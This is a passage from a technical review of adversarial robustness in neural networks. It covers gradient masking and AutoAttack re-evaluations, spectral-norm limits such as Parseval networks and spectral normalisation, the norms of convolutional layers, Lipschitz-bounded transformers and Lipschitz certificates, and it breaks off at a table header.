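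Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to FGSM training. The penalty depends only on the gradients' directions, so rescaling the gradients cannot lower it. Any margin comes from training on the adversarial examples, not from the penalty. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
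|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

GradAlign prevented the collapse and closed most of the gap to ten-step training, but it needs double backpropagation, and training took three times as long as with FGSM alone. At 8/255, two-step PGD alone did slightly better than FGSM with GradAlign. The collapse is also hard to predict. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with plain FGSM did not collapse at any budget up to 6/255, but one trained with random-start FGSM collapsed at 6/255.

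### From training images to test images

The penalties act on training images, but robustness matters on new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw gradients on new images grow during training. Adversarial training has a similar problem, which Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting, where further training after some point lowers robust accuracy on the test set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign does not prevent this. Networks trained with it for up to 200 epochs never collapsed, but their robust accuracy on test images was slightly worse than after 30 epochs. A small penalty on the training set is therefore weak evidence of robustness on new images, and only attacks on test images can show whether the network is robust there.

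### How masked gradients mislead an attack

An attack that follows gradients can fail because no adversarial example exists or because the gradients don't help the attack find one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that researchers had often mistaken the second case for the first. The paper examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

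"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three causes of gradient masking and a way around each. Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels. The attacker keeps that step when running the network but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Other defences make random choices, so a single gradient is mostly noise, and the attacker averages over many random draws. In the rest, gradients vanish or explode through a long computation, and the attacker rewrites the problem in different variables.

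A network's high confidence alone can also mask gradients. If the second weight matrix of the two-layer example is multiplied by 10, FGSM still works, because it uses only the signs of the gradient. If the matrix is multiplied by 1,000, the probability of the wrong class is so small that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero and FGSM fails. Croce and Hein measured this effect on the published defence whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Their version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack ensemble reduced it to 40.22%.

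AutoAttack therefore includes a second loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves this ratio unchanged, so making a network more confident by scaling up its scores does not weaken the attack.

### Attacks and re-tests

The original tests of gradient and Jacobian penalties varied widely in strength. The last column gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the originally reported figure first and the AutoAttack figure second.

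| Work | Attacks in the original tests | AutoAttack re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Doshi-Velez | One-step attacks, direct and transferred; targeted attacks | None by Croce and Hein |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes | DeepFool, FGSM, an attack on single pixels | None by Croce and Hein |
| Hoffman and colleagues | PGD, Carlini–Wagner | None by Croce and Hein |
| Finlay and Oberman | PGD, Carlini–Wagner, two attacks designed to evade masking | None by Croce and Hein |
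| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | PGD with up to 100 steps, a gradient-free attack | 41.4 to 38.5 (Wide ResNet), 36.3 to 33.7 (ResNet-18) |
| Qin and colleagues | Multi-targeted PGD with restarts | 52.81 to 52.84 |
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts | 47.6 to 44.5 (their own re-test) |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | AutoAttack, on ImageNet | Not needed |

CURE lost about 3 points of robust accuracy, roughly as much as ordinary adversarial training did, so its robustness was real. The local linearity result did not change. The outlier was a method by Chan and colleagues that trains a network's Jacobian to look like natural images. Its robust accuracy dropped from 15.5% to 0.26%. The gradient-free part of AutoAttack left that network at 71.43%, while the gradient-based parts brought it close to zero. The gradients were therefore good enough to attack with,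 and the original attack was too weak.

The evidence is weaker for the earliest penalties. One-step attacks and DeepFool cannot rule out masking, so the large gains that Ross and Doshi-Velez and Jakubovitz and Giryes reported may not hold up against a modern attack. Finlay and Oberman tested more carefully, using four attacks. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other three did so for a significant share. The best evidence that a gradient penalty can give real robustness is the ImageNet result of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, who used smooth activations and tested with AutoAttack from the start.

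### What a credible evaluation requires

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not a conclusive one. The public leaderboard RobustBench has adopted it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counts more than 120 defences there, each listed with its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any known attack has reduced it to. The second figure matters because a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness specific to one defence. Researchers who propose a defence should also design an attack against its mechanism.

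Several simple checks can expose gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list the warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the network beats one with full access, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited. Adding steps and restarts should barely change the result. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Rounding errors in the gradients can also make a network look more robust than it is, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion attacked their networks in 32-bit arithmetic even though they had trained them in 16-bit.

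Even accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Xiao and colleagues built a network with a discontinuous activation function and reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, almost entirely through its gradient-free component. When Croce and Hein ran that component alone on 500 images, with twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0%.

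## Limiting the spectral norm of the weights

Unlike penalties on a derivative, limits on the weights bound the network's sensitivity at every input, including test images and altered ones. They also need no derivative with respect to the input, so they add little to the training time. However, the product of the layers' norms is a loose bound on that sensitivity, so limiting it may reduce accuracy without making the network more robust.

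### Four ways to change the singular values

Four common methods restrain the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix. They differ in how they treat the remaining singular values.

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖W‖_F² to the loss. The gradient of this term is λW, so a gradient step on it with learning rate η multiplies W, and therefore every singular value, by 1 − ηλ.

A spectral norm penalty adds (λ/2)σ₁² to the loss, where σ₁ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. Its gradient is λσ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where v₁ is the input direction that W stretches most and u₁ is the output direction W maps it to. A gradient step on the penalty with learning rate η multiplies σ₁ by 1 − ηλ and leaves the other singular values unchanged.

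Spectral normalisation divides W by its largest singular value, σ₁, before the layer uses it. This sets the largest singular value to 1 and scales the others by the same factor. If σ₁ is below 1, the division scales the weights up.

An orthogonality penalty adds a term such as ‖WWᵀ − I‖_F², where I is the identity matrix. For a matrix with no more rows than columns, this term is zero only when every singular value equals 1, so it pushes large singular values down and small ones up.

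The table shows what one application of each method does to a matrix with singular values 2, 1 and 0.5, with a step size of 0.1 for the penalties.

| Method | 2 becomes | 1 becomes | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 1.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 1.4 | 1 | 0.54 |

The three penalties compete with the training loss, so the final norm depends on λ and the data and is not known in advance. Spectral normalisation instead fixes the norm. Yoshida and Miyato argue that their spectral norm penalty is preferable to weight decay because weight decay shrinks the signal in every direction and may lose information about the input, while the spectral penalty hardly affects directions orthogonal to v₁.

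### Power iteration

The penalty and the normalisation both need σ₁ at every training step, and a full singular value decomposition would be too slow. Power iteration estimates σ₁ with two matrix multiplications per round. It starts from a random vector u with one entry per row of W.

1. Multiply u by Wᵀ and divide the result by its length to get v.
2. Multiply v by W. The length of the result is the estimate of σ₁. Divide the result by that length to get the new u.

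Each round multiplies the component of u along each singular direction by the square of the corresponding singular value, then rescales u, so the component along u₁ outgrows the others. For W = diag(2, 1) and a starting vector with equal entries, the ratio of the first entry of u to the second grows by a factor of 4 each round. The estimates of the spectral norm after one, two and three rounds are 1.844, 1.988 and 1.999, and the true value is 2.

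During training, one round per update is usually enough because the optimiser changes W only slightly at each step. The program reuses u from each update as the starting vector for the next, so the estimate improves over many updates and follows the matrix as it changes. Yoshida and Miyato adopted this shortcut in 2017, and later work copied it. However, their printed formula for σ₁ has the ratio upside down and gives 0.5 for the matrix above.

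The power iteration estimate is the factor by which W stretches one particular vector, so it can fall below the true norm but never exceed it. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) note this in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*. They set a limit of 4 on every layer's norm during training and used one round of power iteration per update. When they later ran the iteration to convergence, some layers had norms above 4.

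Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close. If they are 2 and 1.9, the ratio of the first entry to the second grows by only 11% in each round. The estimated norm is still accurate to within 5%, but the estimated direction, which the spectral norm penalty acts on, may be far from v₁. A proof of robustness needs an upper bound on the true norm, so it can't rely on a single round.

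### Penalising the largest singular value

Yoshida and Miyato wanted to improve accuracy on new data, especially after training with large batches, which let many processors share the work of one update but usually lower test accuracy. They compared the spectral norm penalty with no regulariser, weight decay and one-step adversarial training on four combinations of network and data set. VGGNet, NIN and DenseNet are convolutional networks, and STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images. The entries are clean test accuracies in per cent.

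| Network and data | Batch | None | Weight decay | Adversarial training | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 60.7 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 69.7 |
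| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 73.5 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 69.7 |

The spectral penalty had the best accuracy in all four cases with batches of 4096, but in only two with batches of 64, where weight decay was best in both CIFAR-100 cases. Yoshida and Miyato also write that the spectral penalty lost less accuracy than the other methods as the batch size grew. Their figures support this clearly only for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, where the penalty lost 1.2 points and weight decay lost 4.7. In the other three cases adversarial training lost the least, although it started from a lower accuracy.

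The advantage over weight decay at ordinary batch sizes is therefore doubtful, and Johansson and colleagues' later comparison on CIFAR-10 showed none either.

### Parseval networks

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested limiting each layer's norm in 2013, but they ran no experiment. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned the suggestion into an algorithm and tested it against attacks. They wanted each hidden layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and they used an orthogonality penalty to get there. After every ordinary weight update, they apply a second one:

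W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The matrix WWᵀW has the same singular directions as W, and its singular values are the cubes of W's. The update therefore changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. A value of 1 stays the same, larger values fall and smaller ones rise. With β = ½, the update is the simplest version of Björck orthogonalisation, an older iterative method, described in Luo and colleagues' review, for finding the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Cisse and colleagues used a much smaller β. With β = 0.0003, their value for CIFAR-10, a small deviation from 1 shrinks by 0.06% per update, so it halves in about three passes through the data if nothing counteracts the shrinkage.

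Computing WWᵀW is slow for large fully connected layers, so Parseval networks update only a random 30% of the rows in those layers at each step. A standard residual block adds its input to the output of its layers. The sum of two functions with Lipschitz constant 1 can have a constant of 2, so the bound could double at every block. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average, with learned nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

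Parseval training kept the singular values of the weight matrices close to 1, as intended, while ordinary training left them widely spread and weight decay drove many of them close to zero. The activations also used more of the available dimensions. In the third hidden layer of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, 99% of the variation in the activations lay in 0.5% of the dimensions under weight decay, compared with 82% of the dimensions in the Parseval network.

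Cisse and colleagues measured attack strength as a signal-to-noise ratio, which the table converts to the length of the perturbation as a share of the length of the image. The networks are wide residual networks, and the attack is FGSM.

| Training | Clean | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% | 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63 | 90.16 | 85.97 | 76.62 | 67.21 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28 | 93.03 | 90.40 | 81.76 | 69.10 |
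| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval and adversarial | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70 | 65.76 | 57.27 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72 | 72.43 | 66.41 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23 | 67.06 | 62.53 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval and adversarial | 80.19 | 73.41 | 67.16 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

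The Parseval networks were more accurate than ordinary ones on clean images and at every attack strength. They were more accurate than adversarially trained networks under the weakest attacks but clearly less accurate under the strongest. Combining the two methods gave mixed results. On CIFAR-100 under the strongest attack, the combination was 12 points less accurate than adversarial training alone.

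All of these results come from a weak single-step attack. An ordinary network still classified 67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the largest perturbation, whereas the stronger attacks in Finlay and Oberman's tests reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 29% at 2/255. The adversarial training also used one-step examples, which can produce networks that resist only one-step attacks. The gains on clean images and against tiny perturbations look real, but the table isn't enough to show how the method compares with adversarial training.

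### Spectral normalisation in image generators

Spectral normalisation comes from a different problem, the training of generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two networks that train in turn. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell these from real ones. If the discriminator becomes perfect, its output is flat around the generated images, so its derivative with respect to them is zero and the generator cannot learn. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant is a way to avoid this.

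Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide each weight matrix W of the discriminator by its spectral norm σ₁(W), which they estimate with one round of power iteration per update. If every layer's spectral norm is 1 and every activation function has slopes of at most 1, the product bound implies that the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

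The optimiser still stores and updates the unnormalised W, and training differentiates through the division. The gradient with respect to W is

(1/σ₁)(G − c u₁v₁ᵀ),

where G is the gradient with respect to the normalised matrix and c is the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of G and the normalised matrix. The second term acts like a spectral norm penalty with a strength that depends on the data and changes at every step. The difference from the penalty of 2017 is that nobody has to choose λ, and the norm ends up at a set value.

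Miyato and colleagues criticise several earlier methods of limiting the discriminator that competed with spectral normalisation. Weight clipping forces every weight into a narrow range, such as −0.01 to 0.01. Weight normalisation scales each row of the matrix to length 1, which fixes the sum of the squared singular values. Under that constraint, a matrix can stretch a vector most when only one singular value is nonzero, so the discriminator tends to rely on very few features. In their trained networks, the singular values were concentrated under both methods and more evenly spread under spectral normalisation.

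The strongest competitor at the time was a gradient penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It pushes the norm of the discriminator's gradient towards 1 at random points on the lines between real and generated images. It therefore constrains the discriminator only in a region that shifts as the generator learns. It also needs double backpropagation. In the experiments it failed at high learning rates, while spectral normalisation worked across all six optimiser settings.

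Miyato and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a trained classifier's activations on real and generated images. A lower distance is better. They used STL-10 images at 48 × 48 pixels.

| Limit on the discriminator | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Weight normalisation | 34.7 | 73.4 |
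| Orthogonality penalty | 29.0 | 46.7 |
| Spectral normalisation | 29.3 | 53.1 |
| Real images, for comparison | 7.8 | 7.9 |

Spectral normalisation beat the first three and roughly tied with the orthogonality penalty on CIFAR-10, but did worse than the penalty on STL-10. With a residual network and a different loss, it was ahead by about two points on each data set. Miyato and colleagues object to orthogonality penalties because they force the network to use every feature equally, including useless ones. To support this, they showed that widening the discriminator's layers on STL-10 made the results worse with the orthogonality penalty but not with spectral normalisation. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, training collapsed without normalisation. The quality score stopped improving after about 20,000 steps with the orthogonality penalty, but kept rising with spectral normalisation.

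These experiments concern training stability and image quality, and include no adversarial attacks. Researchers have since used spectral normalisation in classifiers too, sometimes together with adversarial training.

### A hard limit as a regulariser

Dividing by σ₁ at every step fixes the norm at 1 even if the network would do better with 0.5 or 3. Gouk and colleagues use a softer rule. After each update, they replace W by

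W / max(1, ‖W‖/λ),

which leaves the matrix alone if its norm is at most λ and otherwise scales it down to λ. The network's Lipschitz constant is then at most λ to the power of the number of layers, up to the errors of power iteration.

This also works with norms other than the spectral norm. If lengths are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the Lipschitz constant of a layer is the largest sum of absolute values along any row of W, and in the ℓ1 norm it is the largest such sum down any column. Both can be computed exactly in a single pass through the weights. Gouk and colleagues recommend them to anyone who needs a guaranteed bound.

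Batch normalisation needs separate treatment. It divides each unit's activation by its standard deviation over the batch and multiplies it by a learned scale, so it can undo any limit on the weights before it. Gouk and colleagues therefore limit the ratio of the learned scale to the standard deviation in the same way as a weight matrix. These are their clean accuracies in per cent for networks in the style of VGG, with λ chosen on held-out training images:

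| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 88.39 | 56.14 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 87.30 | 56.21 |
| Spectral norm limit | 88.98 | 57.51 |
| Dropout | 89.55 | 53.50 |
| Batch normalisation | 90.45 | 64.17 |
| Batch normalisation and spectral norm limit | 93.25 | 70.19 |

The limit alone helped little. With batch normalisation, it added 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on CIFAR-100. On wide residual networks, which already use batch normalisation, the gains were below one point. The spectral norm penalty did slightly worse than the limit in most comparisons, and one wide residual network with the penalty failed to train. The ℓ∞ limit with batch normalisation had the best average accuracy on seven of ten tabular data sets.

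Limits that are useful for accuracy are far too loose to guarantee robustness. With λ = 4 and 19 layers, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion. Tight limits, however, can prevent a network from fitting even simple functions. Gouk and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on a sine wave with small, rapid ripples. With λ = 1, the networks failed to fit the sine wave, although the sine function has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With somewhat larger limits, they fitted the sine wave but not the ripples, as intended.

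### The norm of a convolution

Most of the networks above are convolutional, and the spectral norm of a convolutional layer is harder to compute than it looks from the formulas. A convolutional layer slides a small window over the image and applies the same weights, the kernel, at every position. With a input channels, b output channels and a window of k × k pixels, the kernel has abk² weights. Yoshida and Miyato arrange them in a matrix with b rows and ak² columns and compute its spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues do the same for GANs. This matrix maps one window to one output position. The matrix of the whole layer, which maps the entire image to all output positions, is different and much larger.

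The reshaped kernel can have a smaller norm than the convolution. For example, a one-dimensional, single-channel convolution with kernel (1, 1) adds each entry of a signal to its neighbour. The reshaped kernel is a one-row matrix with norm √2 ≈ 1.41. But the convolution doubles every entry of a constant signal away from the edges, so its norm is 2, or very nearly 2 if the signal is long. Dividing the kernel by 1.41 therefore leaves a layer that can still stretch some signals by a factor of about 1.41. For a 3 × 3 kernel with nine equal positive weights, the true norm is three times that of the reshaped kernel.

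Neighbouring windows overlap, so each pixel appears in up to k² of them, and the layer's norm can be up to k times that of the reshaped kernel. It cannot be less than the reshaped kernel's norm, since the layer stretches an input that fills a single window at least as much as the reshaped kernel does. A 3 × 3 layer whose reshaped kernel has been normalised to 1 can therefore have a true norm anywhere between 1 and 3, and the product of the norms over ten such layers could be as large as 59,049. Cisse and colleagues had accounted for the overlap by dividing the output of a one-dimensional convolution by the square root of the window's width, which guarantees a norm of at most 1 but may make it smaller than necessary.

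Gouk and colleagues correct the estimate by running power iteration on the layer itself, using the ordinary convolution to multiply by W and the transposed convolution, which deep learning software already provides, to multiply by Wᵀ. One image-sized vector goes forwards and backwards, which adds only a few per cent to the time per step. The result accounts for the padding and the stride (the number of pixels by which the window moves).

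Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, found all the singular values at once. They assume that the image wraps around, so that a window which leaves the right edge continues on the left. The Fourier transform then splits the layer into independent parts, one for each spatial frequency. For an image of n × n pixels with m channels in and out, the procedure is:

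1. Pad each of the m² kernel slices with zeros to n × n and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform.
2. For each of the n² frequencies, collect the m² values at that frequency in an m × m matrix.
3. Compute the singular values of each of these small matrices. Together they are exactly the singular values of the layer.

The Fourier transform of the kernel (1, 1) has magnitude 2|cos(θ/2)| at frequency θ. Its maximum is 2, at θ = 0, which corresponds to a constant signal. For a layer with 32 × 32 pixels and 64 channels, the full matrix has 65,536 rows, while the Fourier method needs only 1,024 decompositions of 64 × 64 matrices.

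Knowing every singular value also makes it possible to clip the ones above a limit and keep the rest, which changes the matrix less than scaling all of them. With a limit of 1, clipping turns the singular values 2, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 1 and 0.5, while scaling turns them into 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Clipping may spread the layer's kernel over the whole image, so Sedghi and colleagues then set every weight outside the original window to zero. This can change the norm again, but they found that alternating the two operations every 100 training steps kept it close to the limit.

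Sedghi, Gupta and Long trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 whose layers had spectral norms between 2.5 and 2.8 without any limit. Clipping the norms at 0.5 lowered the test error from 6.2% to 5.3%, and clipping at 1 lowered it to 5.5%. A limit of 0.1 raised the error only to 6.7%, presumably because batch normalisation restored the scale of the signal. Clipping the norm of the reshaped kernel instead gave the same best clean accuracy after they tuned the limit, but a robustness guarantee needs the norm of the layer itself.

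Real layers usually pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the wrap-around result for this case. Even without the adjustment the error is limited, because the matrix of a zero-padded layer is a block of the matrix of a wrap-around layer on a larger image, and a block never has a larger norm than the whole matrix. Layers with a stride above 1 are harder to analyse. According to *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), no practical algorithm computes all their singular values, but power iteration still finds the largest and the smallest. *Fantastic Four* (2019) derives differentiable bounds on the norm that can be used in training. Other researchers parametrise the layer by its singular value decomposition, so that training can control many singular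 values directly, as *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) reports. Others build layers that are orthogonal by design.

Pan and Mishra (2021), in *Fast Approximate Spectral Normalization for Robust Deep Neural Networks*, speed up the spectral norm penalty, which they call normalisation, by splitting each kernel into a horizontal and a vertical one and taking Fourier transforms. On a data set of German traffic signs, an epoch took 18.1 seconds with their method, 29.1 with power iteration and 14.5 without a penalty. They report 92.9% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.1, compared with 88.3% for the original penalty and 61.0% for ordinary training. However, the theorem they use covers only a single channel. Their ordinarily trained network also reached only 83.5% accuracy on clean images, which is low for this data set, so the comparison is weak evidence that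 spectral penalties add robustness to a well-trained network.

### Transformers

The Lipschitz constant of a language model is hard to bound because a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant and residual connections can double the bound at every block. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) redesigns the transformer so that a bound exists and enforces norm limits on all the weights throughout training.

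They changed four parts of the architecture. With N layers, each residual connection gives weight (N − 1)/N to its input and 1/N to the block's output, so a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 no longer raises the bound. Attention divides its scores by the dimension d of the vectors it compares instead of √d, which gives it a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 when its inputs have a root-mean-square size of at most 1. They divide the GELU activation by its maximum slope, 1.1289, and remove layer normalisation, which rescales activations and normally keeps training stable. They measure each weight matrix by the most it can stretch the root-mean-square size of a vector, which for square matrices is the spectral norm.

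Muon, a recent optimiser, adjusts each update so that its singular values are all of similar size and its spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. AdamW, the usual choice, does not guarantee this bound. With Muon, even plain weight decay puts a hard limit on the spectral norm w of a weight matrix. Each step multiplies w by at most 1 − λη, where λ is the weight decay coefficient, and then adds at most η. These effects balance at w = 1/λ, so a norm that starts below 1/λ never exceeds it.

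Newhouse and colleagues also designed a method for Muon, the spectral soft cap, which applies two polynomials to the weight matrix, first x − αx³ and then x + αx³. Polynomials with only odd powers act directly on the singular values, as in Parseval networks, so the method needs no singular value decomposition. With α = 0.1, the singular values 2, 1 and 0.5 become 1.37, 0.97 and 0.499. Large values shrink considerably and small ones hardly change, which approximates clipping. Newhouse and colleagues prove that for any limit there is a smallest α that exactly offsets the largest possible Muon update, so the norm never exceeds the limit. For a limit of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, α is about 0.16.

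In 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 images and Shakespeare's text, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound. Among the methods for limiting the weights, the soft cap, a closer approximation to clipping, and spectral normalisation gave the best trade-off between loss and bound. Two small fully connected networks, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619, both classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without an attack. Under attack, the accuracy of the first fell more slowly as the ℓ2 budget grew. Because both networks had such low clean accuracy, this is weak evidence about networks that people would use.

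On Shakespeare's text, a transformer with 2 million weights and a bound below 2 predicted 60% of the next tokens (pieces of text) correctly. Its loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a larger published baseline that may not have been tuned carefully. The results were very different for a transformer with 145 million weights on internet text. In the table, the limit is the largest norm each weight matrix may have, and accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly.

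| Model | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 |

A Lipschitz bound of 10 reduced accuracy by nearly half relative to the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues matched the baseline only with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. That bound is too large to rule out anything in practice, since it would allow the smallest change that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁵, to move the output by 10²¹⁹. Once the limit on each matrix's spectral norm exceeds 1, activations can outgrow the size at which attention has a Lipschitz constant of 1,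 and the bound multiplies from layer to layer.

The network's activations are far smaller than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160 in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ and 148,480 in the baseline. The limits also stabilised training, since the same architecture diverged without them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also limited weights to stabilise training when it built its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in 2025. Its optimiser, MuonClip, limits the weights that compute the attention scores, to stop those scores from growing out of control.

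## What a Lipschitz bound proves about robustness

Limiting a network's weights can bound its Lipschitz constant, and this bound can prove that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of an input, which a failed attack cannot do. That distance may be too small to be useful.

### The certificate

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, state the result that most later work relies on. Suppose that a network classifies x correctly and that its scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L in the ℓ2 norm. Then no perturbation shorter than

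margin / (√2 L)

can change the prediction.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose a perturbation δ lowers the first by a and raises the second by b. The highest other score cannot rise by more than the largest rise among the other classes, so some class j gains at least b. The scores of the correct class and class j are separate entries in the score vector, which moves by at most L‖δ‖, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The sum a + b is then largest when a = b, where it equals √2 L‖δ‖. The margin therefore falls by at most √2 L‖δ‖, and it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is less than the original margin divided by √2 L.

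The same argument works in other norms. Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which √2 becomes 2^(1/q) and ℓq is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. For ℓ∞ perturbations the factor is 2. They also point out that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network may misclassify an image and still have a certified radius around it, within which the wrong prediction provably does not change.

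The certified radius in the theorem depends on both the margin and the Lipschitz constant. In a plot by Brau and colleagues, the margin of an ordinary residual network was 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a known, small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

In the two-layer example, the margin at x = (1, 1) is 1. The product of the spectral norms is 6, which certifies a radius of 1/(6√2) = 0.118. The true Lipschitz constant is 3, which certifies 0.236. The distance from x to the decision boundary is 0.277.

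The rest of the gap comes from the factor √2, which allows for the worst possible split of the change between the two scores. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give a second version, which multiplies a Lipschitz bound for everything before the last weight matrix by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in that matrix. This length is at most √2 times the matrix's spectral norm, so the result is at least as good as the product bound. In the example, the earlier layers have a bound of 2 and the difference between the rows is (−1, 3), with length 3.16, so the certified radius is 1/(2 × 3.16) = 0.158.

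An ℓ2 certificate gives only a weak guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks on large images. A perturbation that changes each of d pixel values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. On MNIST, an ℓ2 radius of 1.02 corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036. To cover the usual CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the ℓ2 radius would have to be 1.74.

### Slopes within a ball

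The global Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, even if the steep part is far from every image. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, argue that this is the wrong quantity for a good classifier. Ideally the scores would be nearly constant across large regions and change sharply between them. Those sharp changes would make the global constant large and every certificate small.

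Their theorem uses only the slopes near the input. Choose a radius R, and for each other class j let G_j be the length of the longest gradient of the gap f_c − f_j anywhere in the ball of radius R around x, where c is the predicted class. The prediction cannot change within a distance of

min(R, smallest over j of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / G_j).

The proof uses the straight line from x to x + δ. The gap changes by at most the length of δ times the largest norm of its gradient on that line. G_j bounds this norm along the whole line only if the line stays inside the ball, so the certificate cannot exceed R. A larger R raises this cap but may also increase G_j, so one chooses the R that gives the largest certificate. For linear classifiers, the theorem gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

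The table compares the certified radii at two points in the two-layer example. At (1, −1) the second unit is off and the scores are (2, 0), so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 2.

| Method | Radius at (1, 1) | Radius at (1, −1) |
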